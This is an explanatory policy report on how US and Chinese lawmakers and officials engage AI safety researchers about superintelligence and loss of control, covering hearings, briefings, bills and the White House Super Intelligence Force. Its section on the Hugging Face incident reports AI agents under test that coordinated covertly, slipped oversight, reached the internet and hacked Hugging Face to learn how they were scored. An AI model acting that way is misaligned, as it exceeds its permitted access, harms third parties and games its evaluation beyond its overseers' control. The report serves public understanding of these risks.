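# Are US and Chinese policymakers talking to AI safety researchers about superintelligence?

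## What would count as engagement, and who would have to be involved

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have argued for decades about whether anyone can build it and what would happen if someone did. AI safety researchers work on the second question, studying how advanced AI could cause severe harm or escape human control, and how to prevent it. They work at universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies, and the companies that train frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time.

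Most of those companies are American or Chinese. The two governments can fund safety research, set testing rules or agree on limits with each other, and how well they do this depends partly on who explains the technology to them. Some of that explaining happens at public hearings, but much of it happens in private, in both Washington and Beijing, which leaves outsiders little to check.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

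The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of a superintelligence in 2014, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The survey paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats this wording. A program that beats everyone only at chess does not qualify.

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Their abilities might then rise well past the human level, perhaps quickly. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such a system might have preferences that conflict with human survival and the power to act on them, or it might end human life without caring either way. Doubters dispute different steps in this argument. Some of the forecasts behind it treat intelligence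 as if it were processing power, which the same work calls an obvious weakness. Progress may also stall. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically, the last if AI began to speed up AI research. They also described abilities as "jagged", since leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics but still miscounted objects in a picture. Someone who expects rapid progress can still doubt that a very capable system would have its own aims, or that its developers would fail to notice and correct them.

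Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. It does not require superintelligence, and specialists disagree about how bad things must get before the term applies. Bengio and colleagues use a strict definition, adopted by *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), that covers the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, it includes a chatbot getting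 around one of its guardrails.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no adequate common definition of "loss of control" in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. California's Senate Bill 53 still includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify and report. An official who uses the phrase may therefore mean a recent test that went wrong or the permanent end of human authority, and readers have to judge which from the context.

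### What "SI" means in Washington

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. President Trump called for the change in his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, complaining that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, began using the phrase the next day. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official correspondence, reports and websites.

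The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI exactly the meaning that federal law already gives to "artificial intelligence", which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition, although the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new one. Trump has kept promoting the term. In late November he said that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make it mandatory, but The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that the White House and the regulator gave no immediate details.

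Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that the new usage would cause confusion with the scientific one, and it has. Judging by its title, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington agreed with Beijing in September 2026 is about AI in general, and VOA glosses the term that way. According to Mint, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Some members of Congress still use the word in its scientific sense, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who announced a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of "superintelligent AI".

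### The Hugging Face incident

American politicians began to pay much closer attention to loss of control after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for much of the industry. An agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer by itself.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the incident unfolded. The company was testing how well several of its models, with safeguards reduced, could exploit software flaws on 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server meant only to supply software packages, and used the same server to reach the internet. They then looked for answers on outside services. On 10 July one agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed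 online, and over the next two days agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that study risks from AI, then examined part of the episode. More than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the summary in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them. OpenAI says the effort was wasted because the company's scoring code did not work as the agents assumed.

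OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents had they understood what was happening, and did stop them once they understood. The episode therefore falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. It comes much closer to the European definition, because for some days nobody was reliably directing the agents. The episode did not require superintelligence. OpenAI still described it as a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought it might be the last such warning.

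Congress reacted within weeks. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported that two representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, cited the breach when they introduced a bill to require shutdown switches. Republican Jay Obernolte used it to argue for more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. In September, a Republican and a Democratic senator sent OpenAI separate demands for information. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) linked these demands to growing worry in Washington that AI might escape human control.

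### Who decides, and how advice reaches them

In the United States, authority over AI is scattered. The president's own staff matter most when the president takes an interest, as Trump now does. They include Kratsios's office, the National Security Council and, since October 2026, a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force's members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump wrote in a June 2026 executive order that the departments below them must coordinate on the security side of advanced AI (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). CAISI is part of one of these departments, the Department of Commerce.

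In Congress, committee chairs choose which bills advance and which witnesses to call, and party leaders choose what comes to a vote. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. If so, Democrats will take over those posts in January 2027, and researchers' relationships with the outgoing chairs will become less useful.

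Researchers can advise policymakers at hearings, in private briefings or by working with an agency. Hearings are the easiest to document, because the committee names its witnesses and publishes what they said. They are limited as evidence of engagement, though, because members may hold them mainly for show and the witnesses need not be safety researchers. Paul Ohm, a law professor, was among the witnesses when a Senate subcommittee met on 30 September 2026 to discuss "rogue AI" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Private briefings allow franker questions but are harder to document. Researchers can also join an agency's staff, test models alongside it or sit on a task force, which probably gives them more say over details than testifying does.

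Fewer people make the decisions in China than in the US, and less of the advice they receive is public. The Communist Party's Politburo, a small body of senior officials under Xi Jinping, sets the direction. The State Council, the country's cabinet, turns it into policy through bodies such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Cyberspace Administration. The Politburo holds study sessions, at which an invited expert lectures on one subject, and ministries appoint expert committees to advise on plans and standards. Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering also send the leadership policy reports that the public seldom sees. State media normally report the topic of a study session and what Xi said, but not the text of the lecture. So the lack of a public record is weaker evidence that no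 engagement took place in China than it would be for the US Congress.

Governments also receive some advice jointly. The International AI Safety Report had a panel of experts, nominated by governments, to comment on its drafts. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, although many of the writers and advisers work at American institutions. Two of the senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A seat on the panel puts a government's nominee in touch with the research, but it doesn't show that senior officials at home read the report.

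### Researchers, executives and two kinds of talks

"Talking to AI experts" can mean talking to very different people. On the day Trump signed the renaming order, he hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch to discuss the risks of AI. Chief executives know a good deal about their products, but they also have to think about shares, competitors and regulators. A safety researcher at one of their companies may know more about what could go wrong but has limited freedom to say so. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said publicly as he resigned in September 2026 that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

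Independent researchers are freer, but they often depend on companies for access. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face hack and confined them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers spent six days at the company, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee that held the "rogue AI" hearing, most wanted to find out when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing, but the researchers did not establish this. Their findings are still the best outside evidence available to Congress on the episode.

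Talks between the two countries can be official or unofficial. In official talks, which diplomats call track 1, officials speak for their states. In unofficial talks, or track 2, experts and former officials meet without committing anyone. If serving officials join them, the talks are usually called track 1.5. Scientists lead much of the discussion in some unofficial meetings and can discuss loss of control in as much depth as they like. Official talks can bind governments but may include no safety researchers. The specialists VOA consulted about the new government dialogue work on China, technology policy and security. One of them, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought that a channel for reporting AI incidents would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps drawn from existing safety institutions. Joining that staff would be one way for researchers to enter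 the official track.

### Five questions for every case

A photograph of a minister beside a famous scientist proves very little. The same five questions apply to each contact, whichever country it took place in:

1. Who with influence took part? A committee chair or a Politburo member counts for more than a junior aide, though aides often write the text that their superiors sign.
2. Which researchers took part, and who employs them? A meeting with executives alone is contact with the industry.
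3. Was loss of control or superintelligence the subject? Safety in Washington or Beijing can also mean deepfakes, censorship, chip smuggling or child protection, and "SI" on an American agenda settles nothing.
4. Did the contact recur? One lecture may introduce an idea. Officials who call the same people back have presumably found them useful.
5. Can anyone trace a decision to it? This is the hardest test to pass, because several causes usually arrive together. Obernolte argued for a stronger CAISI soon after the Hugging Face breach became public. Had a researcher briefed him that same week, nobody outside his office could say whether the briefing or the headlines had moved him.

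## The US Congress, from the 2023 hearings to the closed briefing of September 2026

Members of Congress have heard researchers warn about losing control of AI since at least 2023. In July of that year, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee took testimony from two academics who work on AI safety, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. It also heard from Dario Amodei, who had done safety research but spoke as chief executive of Anthropic, a company that sells AI models.

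Josh Hawley, who chaired the "rogue AI" hearing of September 2026, was the subcommittee's senior Republican in 2023. Six weeks after hearing the three men, he and the Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence. The researchers may have encouraged the two senators, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already suggested licences to the same subcommittee in May. Congress never passed the proposal.

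That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and colleagues from both parties held nine closed forums with executives, academics and advocates, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In 2024 their working group recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In November 2026 the Democratic senator John Hickenlooper saw too little progress since then, saying, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

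By June 2025 the House committee on competition with China was discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat at the time, told a hearing that AGI "should not be released until we know it's safe". He said he was already working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, welcomed the aim but pointed out that nobody knows how to build an AGI that meets either requirement. Krishnamoorthi's remarks show that a senior member of a committee set up to deal with China wanted limits on American AI as well as Chinese.

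### Campaigners in congressional offices

Campaign groups go from office to office, so they can reach members of Congress outside the committees that hold hearings. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff and helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), the group's leader said it had reached more than 90 US congressional offices as of March 2026. If these were all different offices, the group had reached those of about one in six of the 535 voting members.

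ControlAI reported both figures itself and did not separate meetings with members from meetings with aides. The same report gives a larger figure of 279 lawmakers, but most of them appear to be parliamentarians in Britain, Canada and Germany.

The group's British work best shows what a briefing involves. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), an outside evaluation, ControlAI's staff approach parliamentarians who do not know them, meet them one at a time to discuss human extinction, and then ask them to publicly support binding regulation. By May 2026, sixteen months after it started, the group reported 125 signatories from several parties. American volunteers work similarly. Torres (2026) offers them a one-page card for a 30-minute meeting with a lawmaker, with answers to common objections and a reminder of what to ask for. An accompanying handout collects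 warnings from scientists and company heads, opinion polls, and incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

These are lobbying meetings, run mostly by campaigners who pass on what researchers have found, so a congressional aide who asks a hard technical question may not get an answer from someone who has studied it. But campaigners can also help researchers reach lawmakers. ControlAI says its efforts led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where witnesses included David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both men also appeared at the US Capitol in 2026.

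### Three meetings in April 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because the model could find and exploit security flaws so quickly, and members of Congress took notice. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April with company executives, academics and policy specialists. Some questions were about chatbots in government offices, fake pornography and energy use. Then Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put safeguards in place in time.

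Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told Crane he did not think AI would kill anyone in the room, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because so little is known about how the models work. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, warned about losing the country's competitive edge. Beall had also testified at the China committee's hearing in June 2025, so at least one specialist was being invited back. However, his field is policy, and none of the panellists named in the article does technical research on AI safety.

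Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported on 28 April that the two companies had briefed the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models. They discussed what the models could do to computer networks, including those of critical services with little money for security. The briefing was useful and the danger was real, but it came from the developers themselves and was about cybersecurity rather than superintelligence.

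On 29 April Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, hosted a livestreamed panel of American and Chinese researchers at the Capitol. Tegmark and Krueger took part, and two Chinese scholars joined online: Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), all four thought that the best-known warnings were not exaggerated, including that of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse higher still if AI development goes unregulated.

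Zeng argued that existing systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate what the systems understand. Xue, who was more concerned with governments, called international efforts fragmented and blamed uncertainty about the risks and tension between the US and China.

Sanders complained at the event that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. He overlooked the hearing and forums of 2023, although nothing binding had come of them. His own panel was also a limited way to inform Congress, since Broadband Breakfast mentions no other member taking part. Still, it was unusual for a sitting senator to discuss human extinction in public with a man who advises the Chinese government.

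### The closed briefing of 16 September 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sanders and two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Lori Trahan, each called for a hearing, and 20 representatives wrote to the Speaker. Nothing had come of these requests by early September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a congressional aide as saying that they had vanished "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until 14 September, and House leaders had just cut two more weeks from the House calendar so that members could campaign.

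Sanders went ahead with his own briefing, which needed no committee's approval. In a letter to fellow senators, he cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that week and promised a briefing from some of the world's leading experts (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). He gave the experts, Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an hour on the afternoon of 16 September. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

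Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident for METR and had written that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover by AI.

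Sanders invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat and the only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), which drew on NBC News. Many of the senators who came already agreed with Sanders. If the SBS report is right, Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune did not attend. They were the two Republicans who mattered most to the AI safety bill with the best chance of passing, which they were then negotiating.

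The most repeated line of the day was Hinton's estimate of the time left to act: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he said this to the lawmakers during the briefing, while SBS and HuffPost Greece (2026) report that he said it to reporters afterwards. All three relied on NBC, but two of them agree that he was speaking to reporters, so the lawmakers may not have heard the estimate at the briefing.

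Hinton also told the reporters that forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now speak of only a few. He said AI systems have begun to design better AI, and that the process will get out of control unless people slow it down. He called the Hugging Face incident a "little Chernobyl". The figure of one year is Hinton's own judgement of how long Congress has, and it does not follow directly from the forecasts, on which specialists still disagree widely. Congress usually needs longer than that to pass a major law.

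After the briefing, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, spoke of the last few minutes in which people could still gain meaningful control over agents that had begun to copy themselves. Kennedy warned that AI might improve itself until it became an independent species superior to humans. He said even a 1 per cent chance of that was reason enough to take it seriously, but he did not think Congress was ready to try for a global solution. It is rare for a conservative Republican and a progressive Democrat to leave the same briefing both talking about loss of control in the strict sense. But Sanders had been working on AI bills for weeks and Kennedy already had a shutdown bill, so some of the audience had settled views before Hinton began.

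HuffPost Greece reports that nobody took minutes or testified under oath, because this was a briefing and not a hearing. The same article wrongly credits Kennedy's bill to Hinton, but a private briefing would not normally produce a transcript. The public knows only what participants chose to tell journalists. SBS, NDTV Profit and HuffPost Greece all quote Hinton, and none of them quotes Tegmark or Cotra. Cotra could have told the senators things about the agents' behaviour that no one else outside OpenAI knew well, but no public record shows whether she did or what they asked her. Senators who were absent have no testimony to read, and nobody can check the speakers' forecasts against a transcript.

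### The bills, and what came first

Congress had several bills on advanced AI to consider that autumn, and the briefing produced none of them.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. The bill would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown if a system caused certain kinds of catastrophe, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

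Kennedy's bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a shutdown switch but would let the companies decide whether to use it. He had planned before the briefing to bring it to the Senate floor that Wednesday, as The New York Sun reported in *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a committee or a recorded vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

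Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the idea, saying another study would only cause delay. He may well have been right about the delay, but the committee could have given safety researchers a regular place to testify about superintelligence, with a published record. Neither the briefing nor Kennedy's bill offered that.

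Sanders and Casar went much further. On 3 September they announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compared with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

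With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a lower bar than Bostrom's definition sets, and is closer to AGI. OpenAI's president said on the day of the announcement that his company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, might already qualify as AGI. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could argue for years over whether the ban applied to models already on sale.

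Crowell & Moring describe more specific tests in the bill, including whether a system can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. An expert could measure these abilities more easily than general intelligence. They also resemble the behaviours that safety researchers test for, which suggests that somebody familiar with the research helped draft the bill, although the sponsors' summary does not list any advisers.

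Cruz, Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile working on a narrower bill. By 10 September their unpublished draft was circulating. AI companies and public advocacy groups were sending comments to Senate staff, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Gold's sources saw no other bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Commenting on the draft was probably the most influential channel open to outside experts that month, because it could change the wording of a law. The companies could comment too, and the public cannot see whose comments the staff accepted.

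It is also unclear how much the draft dealt with loss of control. Cruz said it aimed to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which are dangers from people who misuse AI. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were also discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty that general could also cover loss of control.

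On the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". Hinton's warning to senators did not get the Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks moving, and two weeks later Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that there would be no committee vote before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

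| Proposal | First public | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | June 2026 | Trahan is rewriting it, so far without Obernolte's agreement |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | July 2026 | Not passed; Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | 3 September 2026 | Introduced in both chambers in September; not passed |
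| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft | By 10 September 2026 | No bipartisan agreement; Cruz hopes for one in the next Congress |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | By 16 September 2026 | Not passed; Paul blocked the shortcut on 16 September |

The present Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### After the midterms

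Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need four Republicans to pass them. President Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

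Congress had not agreed on what to pass either. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent testing of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and shutdown switches among the leading ideas, and reports that members disagreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. Sanders told the Senate that week that AI development should count as a national emergency. Russell repeated the warning he had given the Senate in 2023, telling AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette.

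Several proposals nonetheless include provisions on loss of control. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that would require developers to report unsafe recursive self-improvement and any loss of control over autonomous agents. Cantwell is in line to take over the committee from Cruz, so her framework could matter more than his stalled draft. The people who write bills have clearly picked up the researchers' vocabulary, though not necessarily from the researchers themselves.

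House members from both parties have also set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the end of November. Its chairs are Moran, the Republican behind the shutdown bill, and Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to find out what happened and advise the rest of Congress, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. That list doesn't include independent researchers, although METR and Redwood did this job after the Hugging Face incident. Hinton's audience in September had no comparable group to follow up on what it heard.

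Hickenlooper has proposed a Senate select committee to consolidate work on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint House-Senate committee, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not stated a position. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

Sanders did not immediately endorse Hickenlooper's idea. He will probably chair the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions from January, and could then call Hinton or Cotra to testify in public and under oath. But the committee usually deals with jobs, schools and medicine, so he may first have to explain why superintelligence falls within its remit.

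## The White House and its Super Intelligence Force

President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026, around the time the Senate's talks on an AI safety bill stalled. Five days later, he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy across the government. None of the people reported to be leading, serving on or advising the Force is an AI safety researcher. Its contacts with AI companies are much better documented than any contacts with independent researchers.

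### The accord of 29 September

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names the six signatories as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell AI services on a huge scale, are not on the list.

The companies promised to monitor what their AI can do through strong internal controls, create internal teams for this, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Their executives also pledged to meet regularly to agree on best practices, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal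 force.

The arrangement closely resembles how publicly traded American companies must check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to supervise the process. It is unclear who drafted the accord. NDTV describes an agreement that Trump brokered with technology leaders and mentions no outside experts. The design suggests that whoever drafted it knew financial regulation, but safety researchers have also argued for outside audits and may have influenced it.

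Auditing an AI model is harder than auditing accounts. Accountants follow detailed shared rules, while AI specialists still disagree about what "loss of control" means. An auditor who finds that a model sometimes ignores instructions has no agreed threshold for calling it unsafe.

Members of the Force met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarises the White House's statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

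By the end of December the companies are also to announce how they will monitor the "alignment" of their models, researchers' term for whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intended. The stated purpose is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. So the companies and the White House have agreed to work on one form of loss of control, at least in the looser European sense.

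The auditor's job is probably the most promising part of the accord for researchers outside the companies. An organisation such as METR could do it, but so could an accounting or cybersecurity firm that has never studied loss of control. The companies will hire the auditors and presumably pay them. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it depended on OpenAI only for access. An auditor that also depends on the company for fees would be in a weaker position.

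### Who sits on the Force

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is "not an AI researcher or technology executive", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He spent most of his career at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped establish the cybersecurity practice. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term and was later the federal prosecutor for the Southern District of New York. He became director of national intelligence in August 2026, two months before Trump made him chair of the Force.

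The jobs in the table below come mostly from Clayton's account of the first meeting, in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

| Person | Post | Job on the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair; helps lead the working group on the accord |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Vice chair; reporting and response |
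| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair; critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair; law enforcement and responsibility |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Helps lead the working group on the accord |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist, outside government | Leads the study of AI risk |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state, outside government | Outside adviser |

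Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent also serve on the force. Bessent has discussed AI with Chinese officials too. Clayton defended the line-up by pointing to its "diverse skill sets", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Those skills are relevant to defending power stations or prosecuting fraud, but nobody in the table has the research background to judge how serious it would be if a company reported that its model had hidden its abilities during a test. They would have to ask their staff or someone outside.

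Sacks is the outside adviser with the most influence over how the Force understands AI risk. He was Trump's AI czar until March 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*) and now leads the risk study. The Force has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on AI risk, apparently as part of the same work. The White House webpage *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council as bringing together the country's "foremost luminaries in science and technology". That could mean physicists and company founders as easily as people who study loss of control, so a great deal depends on whom the council consults.

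Some members also disagree with each other. One of the Force's tasks is to reconcile Cabinet factions that Curi (2026) called "fiercely divided" in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Outside experts sometimes gain influence in such disputes because each side wants evidence for its position, but they can also lose it if officials come to see them as belonging to one side.

### The charter and its deadline

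By the time Trump announced the Force on 4 October, Clayton had said that it would report within 120 days. The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from that meeting, which puts the deadline around 12 February 2027. Counting from the announcement would put it on 1 February.

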